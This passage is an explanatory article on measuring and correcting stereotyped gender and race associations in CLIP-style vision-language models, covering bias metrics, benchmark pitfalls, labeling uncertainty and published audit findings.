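# Auditing and correcting stereotyped associations in vision-language models

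## What is a stereotyped association in a vision-language model?

A stereotyped association in a vision-language model is a systematic link between a social group and a trait, role or object that the input does not justify. Vision-language models are AI systems that connect pictures with words. Depending on the model, they find photos that match a phrase, write captions, answer questions about an image or produce a new image from a prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of images paired with text, mostly from the web, and the models absorb stereotypes from this data.

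CLIP, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2021, returns mostly men when asked for the best matches to "a photo of a CEO" from about 10,000 face photos, half of men and half of women. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. The phrase mentions no gender, and a cropped face does not show a person's job. They give no percentage for that query, but their average skew score over 41 occupations corresponds to roughly 700 of the top 1,000 faces being of a single gender. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, describe the same male skew for "a photo of a doctor". "Men" and "women" here are the labels annotators gave the faces, which may differ from how the people identify.

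### How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into another list of the same length. Such a list is called an embedding, and it works as a vector in a space of several hundred dimensions that pictures and phrases share. To compare two embeddings u and v, CLIP uses cosine similarity:

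cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N = 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image to every text. Of the N² scores, N belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. For each image, a softmax function turns the scores of all the texts into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the matching text's share. The same calculation is repeated for each text across all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two. Lowering this loss makes real pairs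 more similar relative to mismatches.

This objective does not distinguish what a word means from what usually appears beside it. If most photos with "CEO" in the caption show men, a text vector for "CEO" that is closer to the visual features of male faces will score better on real pairs, on average, so training will push the vector in that direction. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) lists CEO and engineer among the occupations that do skew male in the training data of an image generator.

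Once trained, the encoders can handle tasks they weren't specifically trained for, which researchers call "zero-shot" use. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) describes how two such tasks work. Image search embeds the query and all the images, ranks the images by cosine similarity to the query, and keeps the top k. Classification embeds each candidate label as a phrase, such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a doctor", and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's.

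Search ranks many images against one text, while classification ranks many texts against one image. A single association can cause harm in both tasks. For example, a woman's photo can rank low in a search for doctors and also be labeled "nurse". Very small differences in similarity can have a large effect because CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, before applying the softmax. At that cap, a photo with a similarity of 0.26 to "nurse" and 0.25 to "doctor" is scored 73% nurse and 27% doctor.

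### How an association can pass from model to model

Many developers build new systems around CLIP's encoders instead of training their own. For example, CLIP-CAP, the captioning model that Ali and colleagues tested, keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed. A small trained network converts each image embedding into input for the language model GPT-2, which writes a caption describing the image. If the embedding of a blurred figure at a stove already leans toward "woman", GPT-2 receives that association along with the rest of the visual information and may well write that the figure is a woman.

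Visual assistants, which answer questions about images, have a similar design but use a larger language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen language model, Phi-3, through a two-layer network. They trained this network first on captions and then on questions and instructions. Some assistants use an image encoder other than CLIP's. An and colleagues mainly studied two assistants: LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder, and InternVL2, which has its own.

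It is unclear whether an assistant inherits stereotypes from its image encoder. Ramos and colleagues built assistants on ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias, then ran 28 comparisons between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished system. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and none reached significance. They also found that the ten systems' image representations grew more alike during training, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. They argue that adapting to the same frozen language model makes the encoders' initial differences largely irrelevant. With only ten models, the study could have missed moderate transfer. Still, a developer can't assume that a less biased encoder will give a less biased assistant. An encoder's biases can affect results more directly when a system uses its embeddings without retraining. *Biases Propagate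 in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared associations in the embedding space with the results of searches that use the same embeddings, and Ramos and colleagues cite it as evidence that CLIP's biases do affect such tasks.

Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, uses a CLIP text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors. A second network starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by these vectors at each step. If the vector for "CEO" is associated with men, it pushes the picture toward a man from the first step on.

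Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, tested this route directly. They replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a version whose gender lean they had reduced, then made 100 images for each occupation prompt. Human workers labeled the gender of the people shown. The disparity score fell from 0.51 to 0.39, which means the majority gender's average share dropped from about 86% to about 78%. Since only the encoder changed, it accounts for that drop. The remaining skew could come from the image-making network or from any lean left in the encoder.

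### Four problems under one name

Researchers use the word "bias" for several faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. In *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of harm: allocational harm, where resources or opportunities go unevenly to different groups, and representational harm, where a system portrays a group unfavorably or fails to recognize it.

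A stereotyped association can cause both representational and allocational harm. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran CLIP on photos of members of the US Congress and found that it attached the labels "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to the men. Everyone in the photos held the same job, so their occupation can't explain the difference. The harm is representational when a search engine repeats this old stereotype about who holds power, and allocational when somebody uses the scores to choose people. Ali and colleagues give the example of a company picking out "hard workers" from résumé photographs.

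Unequal accuracy means that a model performs the same task worse for one group than for another. Hirota and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which CLIP recognized umbrellas more accurately in pictures of women than in pictures of men. Such a gap harms people who depend on the model's answers, such as a blind user whose captioning tool makes more mistakes about some people than about others. An association between women and umbrellas could produce the gap, but so could blurry photos or a shortage of training examples. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a stereotype either, because some tasks, such as ranking photos that show only a face for "CEO", have no right answer to score against.

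Under-representation means that a group appears too rarely in a dataset or a set of results. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) found that for gender-neutral searches on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos, about 6.4 of the 10 images CLIP returned showed men. Ali and colleagues object that this figure doesn't account for how many men and women the collection contains. If it has more pictures of men, a search with no gender preference will also return more men. That explanation doesn't apply to the CEO example, which uses a balanced set of faces.

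Under-representation matters even when the model doesn't add to it. Ali and colleagues mention recruiting material, where people who never see a scientist like themselves may decide that science is not for them. But correcting under-representation can conflict with correcting a stereotype. If a collection has 900 suitable photos of men and 100 of women, a search that treats every photo alike returns about nine men in every ten results, while a search that aims for diversity returns five. Both searches work as intended, but no search can do both, so the choice depends on what the results are for.

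Demeaning labels are the crudest of these faults. Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a public set of face photos labeled by gender, age and race. They added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" to the possible labels, along with three related to crime. CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of the Black faces and to under 8% of the faces in every other racial group. Equal rates across groups would be a poor goal here, because a model that labeled 5% of the faces in every group "gorilla" would meet it and still demean people.

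### Testing from outside and from inside

A black-box audit uses only the scores, text, images or final embeddings that a model returns. For the CEO case, that means running the query, counting the men and women among the top results, and repeating this with other jobs and wordings. Such an audit needs no access to the model's workings and measures what users get, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that CLIP often gave crime-related or non-human labels to young people, so they added "child" to the label options and reran the test on the same model. Among faces aged 10 to 19, the share given crime-related or non-human labels fell from 29.5% to 14.7%.

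An internal audit examines or changes a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) or the components that produce them. In the CEO case, an auditor could record the activations for male and female faces, look for a component that responds to only one of them, remove its contribution and repeat the search. The component might be an attention head (one of the parallel units that move information within a transformer) or a feature that a sparse autoencoder (a small add-on network) has extracted from the activations.

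An and colleagues argue for correcting stereotypes inside the model. They say corrections that ignore a model's internal dynamics "merely alleviate surface-level symptoms of biased behavior" and often damage its other abilities, because nobody knows which parts carry the stereotype. That's a reasonable suspicion, but finding where a model represents gender doesn't necessarily locate a stereotype. CLIP needs some representation of gender to handle a search for "a female doctor". The stereotype is in the connection between that representation and words like "CEO", and a component that activates for male faces may have little to do with that connection.

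Whether an audit is black-box or internal also depends on the model. A CLIP-style model's final embedding is an output, since the encoders exist to produce it. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which measured associations among the embeddings of 131 CLIP models, is therefore a black-box audit in the sense used here, even though Lee and colleagues call bias in the embedding space "intrinsic". Inside a visual assistant, the same image vector is internal, because the user sees only the generated text.

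The question is whether internal audits locate and correct stereotyped associations better than black-box audits do. An internal audit that locates them better should find associations that output tests missed, or identify a component whose removal changes the CEO results more than removing a random component does. One that corrects them better should reduce the stereotype more than an output-based method does, for the same loss of performance elsewhere.

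## How is an association measured from outputs, and what do the numbers mean?

A black-box audit usually produces a single number, such as a MaxSkew of 0.35 or an effect size of 0.8. These numbers use different scales, and most have no natural pass mark. They also depend on the auditor's choice of photos, wording and labels, which can change a score more than switching models does.

### Shares of search results

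Audits of image search often report MaxSkew, a measure that comes from hiring. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used it at LinkedIn to check whether ranked lists of job candidates matched a chosen mix of groups. The calculation starts with the skew of each group among the top k results:

Skew(group) = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share)

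MaxSkew is the largest of these values, so it describes the most over-represented group. MinSkew is the smallest.

If 70 of the top 100 results for "a photo of a CEO" show men and the target is half, the skew is ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34. Multiplying the target by e raised to the MaxSkew gives the share of the most overrepresented group. With two genders and a target of half, a MaxSkew of 0.35 means about 71% of the results show one gender, and 0.10 means about 55%. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, when every result shows the same gender. With seven racial groups and equal targets, the maximum is 1.95, and 0.35 means that one group has 20% of the results instead of 14%. Gender and race scores are therefore not comparable.

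Skew also depends on the base of the logarithm. Geyik and colleagues define it with the natural logarithm, but their worked example gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value, instead of −0.69. The same mistake in the CEO search would give a skew of 0.15 instead of 0.34.

Published scores are averages over many queries, so very different results can produce the same score. One query with balanced results (0) and one that returns only men (0.69) average 0.35, the same as two queries that each return 71% men. Skews in opposite directions don't cancel out. If "doctor" returns 70% men and "nurse" returns 70% women, the average is still 0.34. This makes the average useful for detecting stereotypes, but it doesn't show which gender is overrepresented for each job.

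Chance alone also produces a positive score, because one gender will usually appear slightly more often. If a search chose the gender of each face by coin flip, its MaxSkew would average about 0.21 for the top 10 results, 0.08 for the top 100 and 0.02 for the top 1,000. A score of 0.20 is therefore close to the chance average for 10 results but well above it for 100 or more.

An association score can depend more on the photo collection than on the model. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran one CLIP model on three collections and got average gender scores of 0.11 on UTKFace, 0.22 on FairFace and 0.48 on FACET. With a target of half, those scores correspond to shares of 56%, 62% and 81%. Four CLIP models of different sizes ranged only from 0.14 to 0.22 on FairFace. UTKFace and FairFace contain faces, while FACET has full-body photos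 that often show clothes, tools and workplaces. These details may justify part of FACET's higher score, and a collection with more men than women would also raise it.

MaxSkew covers one group at one cut-off. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines all the groups:

KL = Σ share × ln(share / target share)

For the CEO search, the divergence is 0.70 × 0.34 + 0.30 × (−0.51) = 0.08. Geyik and colleagues also define a version for whole rankings, NDKL, which computes the divergence for the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, and averages the values with more weight on the early positions. It therefore reflects whether women appear on the first page or only far down the list. But they note that NDKL is the same whichever gender is ahead and is harder to interpret than skew. It also can't reach zero, its ideal value, when the target is half women, because a list of one result always shows a single gender.

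### Choosing the target

All of these scores need a target, which statistics can't determine. Geyik and colleagues say it could come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, says skew has "strong normativity" because someone has to decide what share each group should have. CLIP audits often use equal shares. *They're All Doctors* (2024), for example, sets each group's target to one divided by the number of groups.

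The table below scores the same result, 70 men and 30 women, against three targets. The workforce and training-data shares are invented for the example.

| Target | Skew for men | Skew for women | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (50% men) | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.34 (too many men) |
| Labor statistics (70% men) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data (80% men) | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 (too many women) |

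An auditor who tolerates scores up to 0.10 would pass this search when comparing it with labor statistics but fail it when comparing it with equal shares. The search would also fail when compared with the training data, in that case because it shows too many women.

Comparing a model's outputs with labor statistics shows whether it exaggerates the existing imbalance in a job. Comparing them with its training data shows whether it adds to the imbalance it learned from, but a model that copied every stereotype in that data exactly would get a perfect score. The training-data comparison has become more practical since *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added gender and race labels for about 200 million people in a widely used training collection.

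The most direct test for a stereotyped association is whether a search returns equal shares of men and women, provided that the photo pool is balanced and the photos give no evidence about anyone's job. If the pool isn't balanced, its own gender shares are a better target. Ranking men above women on gender alone in a search for chief executives is stereotyping in the ordinary sense, even though a man's face is weak statistical evidence that he is a chief executive when most chief executives are men.

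### Distances between embeddings

Some audits compare embeddings directly, without running a search. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) introduced the image embedding association test (iEAT). They modeled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories.

The test needs four sets of pictures. For gender and career, A might contain pictures of men, B pictures of women, X career scenes such as offices, and Y family scenes. Each scene w gets a score for how much closer it lies to the men than to the women:

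s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the career scenes with the family scenes:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means the model associates career with men and family with women, a negative d means the reverse, and 0 means no difference. With sets of equal size, d stays between −2 and 2. To get a p-value, the auditor splits the scenes into two equal groups in every possible way and calculates the fraction of splits that give a larger difference than the original grouping.

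Suppose career scenes lie 0.02 closer to men on average, family scenes lie 0.02 closer to women, and the standard deviation is 0.04. Then the effect size, d, is 1.0, which most psychologists would call large. If all three numbers were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.0. It measures how cleanly the two sets of scenes separate, so it can't be converted into a share of search results.

Steed and Caliskan also caution that their effect sizes are not comparable with those from human tests, and that a positive result applies only to the pictures used, unless those pictures represent the concept well. Nor, they note, does a null result show that a model is free of bias. Seven of the 15 human tests they repeated on image models showed no significant human-like bias, and all seven used only small sets of pictures.

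The test can also produce false positives. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) applied it to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about people, and still got significant results in some categories that combine race and gender. The paper concludes that its results for these combined categories are likely false positives. Differences in color, lighting or background between the picture sets could produce such a result.

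The choice of examples also affects trained models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reports a variance of 0.62 in effect sizes (a standard deviation of about 0.8) with the pictures and words from the original tests. Results can conflict even within a single CLIP model. Zhang and colleagues found a significant link between men and careers in its image embeddings but not in its text embeddings. For gender and science, the text embeddings gave a large negative effect, while the image embeddings gave a small positive one that wasn't significant. An iEAT result for one encoder is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a search uses both.

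### Labels, captions and answers

When a model assigns labels, an auditor can check whether men and women in the same job receive the same ones. Cramér's V measures the difference on a scale from 0 (identical patterns of labels) to 1. It builds on the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed count O in each cell of a table of groups and labels with the count E expected if group made no difference:

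χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1)))

N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of labels. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) report a V of 0.399 for photos of doctors. The model labeled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as "nurse". With equal numbers of men and women, and all labels other than "nurse" combined into one, those two rates would give a V of 0.39.

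V does not show which group the model mislabels more often. Photos of nurses score 0.450, but most of the errors are on photos of men. The model labeled 20.1% of male nurses "doctor" and only 3.1% of female nurses. V also rises when a model makes more random mistakes about one group, so the table of labels has to accompany the score.

Captions are harder to score, because a stereotype can be anywhere in a sentence. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, compare several measures. Bias amplification counts how often each word appears with each gender. Let b be the share of training captions with a given word that describe one gender, and b̂ the same share in the model's captions. Then:

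BA = average over words of (b̂ − b), counting only the gender for which b is above one half

If women appear in 60% of the training captions with "cooking" and in 70% of the model's captions with that word, the word contributes 0.10 to the average. The measure treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated, and it doesn't adjust for how many men and women the dataset contains. MS-COCO has 2.25 times as many men as women, so most objects count as male.

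Leakage replaces word counts with a classifier that guesses a person's gender. It is the classifier's accuracy on the model's output minus its accuracy on the human annotations. Hirota and colleagues adapted this idea to captions in a measure they call LIC. They hide words such as "woman" and "he", train a classifier to guess the gender from what remains, and compute:

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

LIC_M is the classifier's average confidence on the model's captions, with wrong guesses counted as zero, and LIC_D is the same for human captions. Both are multiplied by 100. If captions held no clue, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of one half, so the unbiased value of each is 25. The nine captioning models tested scored between 43.2 and 51.3, and the human captions scored 38 to 40. Some of these clues are legitimate, such as a dress that is in the photo, and subtracting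 LIC_D from LIC_M partly corrects for them.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so whether a correction looks like a success or a failure can depend on which measure a team reports. One of the nine models, NIC+Equalizer, includes a correction that makes it choose gender words based on the person instead of the surroundings. Compared with the uncorrected model, it had a lower rate of gender errors (7.7% versus 12.9%) and lower bias amplification (5.08 versus 6.07, in hundredths), but a higher LIC (11.8 versus 7.2). It named the right gender more often, but the rest of the sentence was more typical of that gender.

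LIC also depends on the language network behind the classifier. For the least biased model, NIC, it was 3.7 with one network, indicating amplification, and −0.8 with another, indicating a slight reduction. Hirota and colleagues still call LIC robust because NIC always scored lowest and NIC+Equalizer highest. That supports using LIC to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular model amplifies bias. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, add that LIC can't identify the source of the amplification. A model might write "woman" because it detected a knife, or "knife" because it detected a woman. They propose a directional measure that separates these cases and depends less on the choice of network.

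For visual assistants, the simplest measure is the difference in "yes" answers. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) asks whether the person in a photo has a trait, skill or job that the photo can't reveal, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as options. The score is:

gap = average probability of "yes" for photos of men − average probability of "yes" for photos of women

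A gap of 0.05 means that "yes" is five percentage points more likely for men. The study counts a gap as bias if a t-test gives p < 0.001, and ranks models by the share of traits that pass this threshold. Each photo set contains about 500 men and 500 women, so a gap of 0.025 is enough to be significant if the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.10. A model with many small gaps can therefore rank as more biased than a model with a few large ones.

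### Testing the tests

A benchmark for visual bias should require the model to use the image. *debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several benchmarks do this by running them with and without the images. On VLStereoSet, where a model chooses between stereotypical and other captions and a lower score is better, the models scored 50 to 60 without any image, compared with 33 for random guessing. Adding the images reduced the scores by only 5 to 15 points, so most of the measured bias comes from the wording of the captions. On PATA, a set of about 5,000 web photos of people in various scenes, accuracy stayed the same or fell when the models received the photos.

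The fault is in the caption-choice task, and the PATA photos are still useful. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, for example, uses them with its own questions.

Sasse and colleagues recommend two portrait collections, UTKFace and CelebA, where images raised accuracy scores by 60 to 70 points. Models need the images to do well on these tests, but it's less clear that the tests measure stereotypes. The CelebA questions are about blond hair and heavy makeup, and the fairness score is the demographic parity ratio, which is the lowest rate of "yes" in any group divided by the highest. Without images, the assistant LLaVA 34B got a perfect 1.00 on the makeup question. With images, its accuracy score rose from 29 to 76 and its ratio fell to 0.03. If the women in the photos wear more makeup than the men, any accurate model will have a low ratio.

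They also tested models on VisoGender, where a model must pick the right pronoun for someone shown at work. Three versions of LLaVA got 96% to 99% right on photos of one person, which leaves little room for a gender gap to appear. The researchers then added a false description of the people's gender to the question. LLaVA 34B's accuracy on the same photos fell from 99% to 80%, and a gap of 2 points in favor of men grew to 41. They take this as evidence of hidden bias and used the harder version to test a correction based on sparse autoencoders. However, the results also depend on how easily text misleads a model. For another version of LLaVA, on photos of two people, adding the false description turned a 20-point gap in favor of men into a 9-point gap in favor of women, so it is hard to treat the gap as a stable property of the model.

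Ordinary changes in wording can also affect the results. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* guards against this with 648 variations of the prompt for each group of questions. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the question "Is there a male doctor in the photo?" and then replaces "male" with "female". In one assistant, InstructBLIP, removing the occupation from the question raised the image-processing layers' contribution to the gender effect from almost none of it to most of it. An audit that uses only one phrasing can't show whether its result would hold with another.

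Quality scores can have the same stereotypes as the models they assess. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, collected photos of male and female doctors and nurses and scored all of them against both words. The men averaged higher for "doctor" (0.800, against 0.780 for the women), and the women averaged higher for "nurse" (0.833, against 0.772 for the men). Better photos of one gender would raise that gender's scores for both words, so photo quality can't explain the reversal. But the set was small and hand-picked from Google Images, and the men may have been dressed more like typical doctors.

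By these averages, an image generator that draws only male doctors would score about 1.3% higher than one that draws equal numbers of men and women, and one that draws only female nurses would score about 3.8% higher. A successful correction could therefore look like a loss of quality. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest scoring each image against "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher value. In their test, this score stayed roughly constant as the gender mix changed.

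### Perceived gender and race

Every measure that compares groups needs someone or something to assign people to them. For gender, most datasets offer only "male" and "female". FACET has a third category, but Yasser and colleagues found only 55 non-binary people in their 25,416 images, with at most 10 in any one job. They required at least 20 people per group for a statistical test, so they left non-binary people out. Results like theirs don't show how a model treats non-binary people.

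Race labels are much less certain than gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On race, the two people reached only 0.654, and agreement between people and the automatic classifier was nearly the same, at 0.638. The classifier is thus about as reliable as a second person, but neither gives a firm standard. Annotators often disagreed about whether someone looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether someone looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. A small difference between those groups in an audit could come from the labels alone.

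The same study found no confusion between men and women when it compared the classifier's labels with human labels. However, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human annotators chose "unclear". On FACET, its labels matched the existing ones 90% of the time. Random errors at that rate make a skew look smaller. If 80% of the results show men and one label in ten is wrong, the measured share is 74%, and MaxSkew falls from 0.47 to 0.39.

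Labeling errors that follow a stereotype can make a skew look larger than it is. In one experiment, Kuchlous and colleagues used CLIP to sort generated portraits of 146 professions into men and women. If CLIP treats a firefighter's helmet as a sign of a man, it will label too many firefighters as men. People in generated images also have no real identity to check the labels against. In another experiment, two reviewers labeled small, low-quality images by hand and kept only those they could agree on, which left 109 of 170 generated nurses.

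## What have audits of CLIP-style models found, and how much traces to the training data?

### The first audits

One of the first audits of CLIP came from OpenAI itself. In the FairFace test described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model 21 labels to choose from: 14 combinations of race and gender, the four non-human labels and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP picked a crime-related label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It did so for about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of people between 20 and 60. The rates also varied by race:

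| People in the photos | Given a crime-related label | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The non-human column matches an old racist insult. The crime column is harder to interpret because White faces have the highest rate. One possible reason is that a face counts as "thief" whenever that word scores higher than all 14 race and gender labels, so the error rate depends partly on how well the correct label fits.

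Some evidence suggests that racial labels fit White faces badly. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) had CLIP label images of people with either "a photo of a person" or a label that names a race or ethnicity. CLIP assigned the plain label to 47.9% of images of White people, but to 5.0% or less of images of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino people. If "White man" is a weak match for images of White men, CLIP will more often label them "thief" instead. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to read the crime column as a ranking of stereotypes.

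Adding the label "child" halved the errors for teenagers but barely affected adults. For people in their fifties, the combined rate of crime-related and non-human labels went from 19.1% to 18.6%. This difference also points to competition between labels. CLIP had assigned offensive labels to young people partly because the list had no label that described them well.

Agarwal and colleagues' test on members of Congress shows that the probability cut-off also affects what an audit finds. They counted every label to which CLIP gave more than a minimum probability. With the minimum at 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men, which an auditor who read only the top label would have missed.

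In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, link being American with being White. They used standardized portraits of people who identify as Asian, Black, Latino or White. In all three models, White faces were closer than Asian faces to words like "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "other", with effect sizes above 0.4. White faces were also closer to the ideas of patriotism and being born in America, but further from that of treating people of all backgrounds equally. Psychologists had found the same pattern in people.

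The association also affected the models' outputs. Researchers asked BLIP, which can answer questions about photos, whether the person shown was American. It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. The researchers also gave a CLIP-guided image generator a portrait of a Black person and the prompt "an American person". Over 80 steps, the skin on the forehead became 35% brighter on average.

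Another of their results is weaker. They asked the models for photos of people who live in each US state, and compared the number of Black faces with the implicit racial bias of the state's White residents. The correlation was 0.63 for CLIP and 0.60 for the state's actual demographics. With only 51 data points (the states and the District of Columbia), the correlations are too close to tell apart.

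Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, extended the audit to 374 words, including "ambitious", "criminal" and "homemaker". To avoid competing labels, they ran each word as a separate image search on FairFace and looked at the top 100 results. They also calculated an effect size for each group by subtracting everyone else's average similarity to the word from the group's own, then dividing by the standard deviation.

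In OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, "terrorist" was very strongly associated with Middle Eastern faces, with an effect size of 1.05. More than half of the top results for "homemaker" were Indian women, a link that an audit of gender alone or race alone would have obscured. Searches for "CEO" returned White men.

Other examples from the study are less convincing. The highest-scoring crime-related word was "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). Every group must have a highest-scoring word, and these effects are at most about a third the size of the one for "terrorist".

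Across the four models in the study, gender bias was greatest for occupations, which fits with CLIP often labeling female doctors "nurse" on FACET. Racial bias was greatest for words about religion, politics and education. DebiasCLIP, which was trained to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. It also linked Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" more strongly than OpenAI's model did. Correcting one bias may make another worse, as Hamidieh and colleagues warn, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction because DebiasCLIP and OpenAI's model also have different image encoders (ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32).

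### One model, two sets of associations

A search uses both of CLIP's encoders, so it can reveal an association without showing which encoder is responsible. Zhang and colleagues tested the encoders separately and found a link between men and careers only in the image embeddings, but racial bias was typical of the text embeddings. When they plotted text embeddings for phrases that differed in skin tone, the phrases formed two clusters, one for each tone. The plot is weaker evidence of a stereotype than the association tests, because an encoder should distinguish phrases that describe different people.

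The arithmetic of a search explains why a test of one encoder can miss a bias. Let t be the text embedding of "a photo of a CEO", and let m and w be the average image embeddings of men and women, with every embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging. The average advantage of men in the search is:

t · m − t · w = t · (m − w)

An image-only test such as iEAT measures m − w against pictures of offices and doesn't use the word "CEO". A text-only test includes t, but compares it with words like "man" and "woman" instead of with faces. The difference between those two words can point in a different direction from the difference between the faces. A model could therefore pass both tests and still rank men first, or fail one and produce balanced results.

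*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* tested whether 131 CLIP models place social groups closer to pleasant or to unpleasant things, using every combination of pictures and words. When pictures represented "pleasant" and "unpleasant", photos of White people scored on average as more pleasant than photos of Black people. When words were used instead, the result reversed. The results for age also conflicted, with older people scoring as more pleasant in tests with only pictures and younger people in tests with only text. An audit meant to predict search results should test images against text, because that is the comparison a search makes.

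### Have newer and larger models changed the picture?

Larger encoders and larger datasets have not reliably reduced these biases. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with versions of OpenCLIP that differ in encoder size and amount of training data. The OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION, a family of public image-text datasets, while OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data.

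They call their measure Max Skew, but it is not the logarithm defined earlier. It is the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the gap is 0.50, because the first rate is 50% higher. For race, they average the gap over all pairs of groups. These are their results for crime-related labels on FairFace:

| Model | Training pairs | Image encoder | Gender gap | Race gap |
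|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | smaller | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| CLIP | 400 million | larger | 0.23 | 5.28 |
| OpenCLIP | 400 million | smaller | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| OpenCLIP | 400 million | larger | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | smaller | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | larger | 2.65 | 4.02 |

On these photos, the model with the larger encoder had the larger race gap in every pair. Its gender gap was smaller for CLIP but larger for OpenCLIP. More data increased the gender gap for both encoder sizes, but on PATA, the set of web photos, it reduced the larger OpenCLIP model's gender gap from 3.10 to 1.24.

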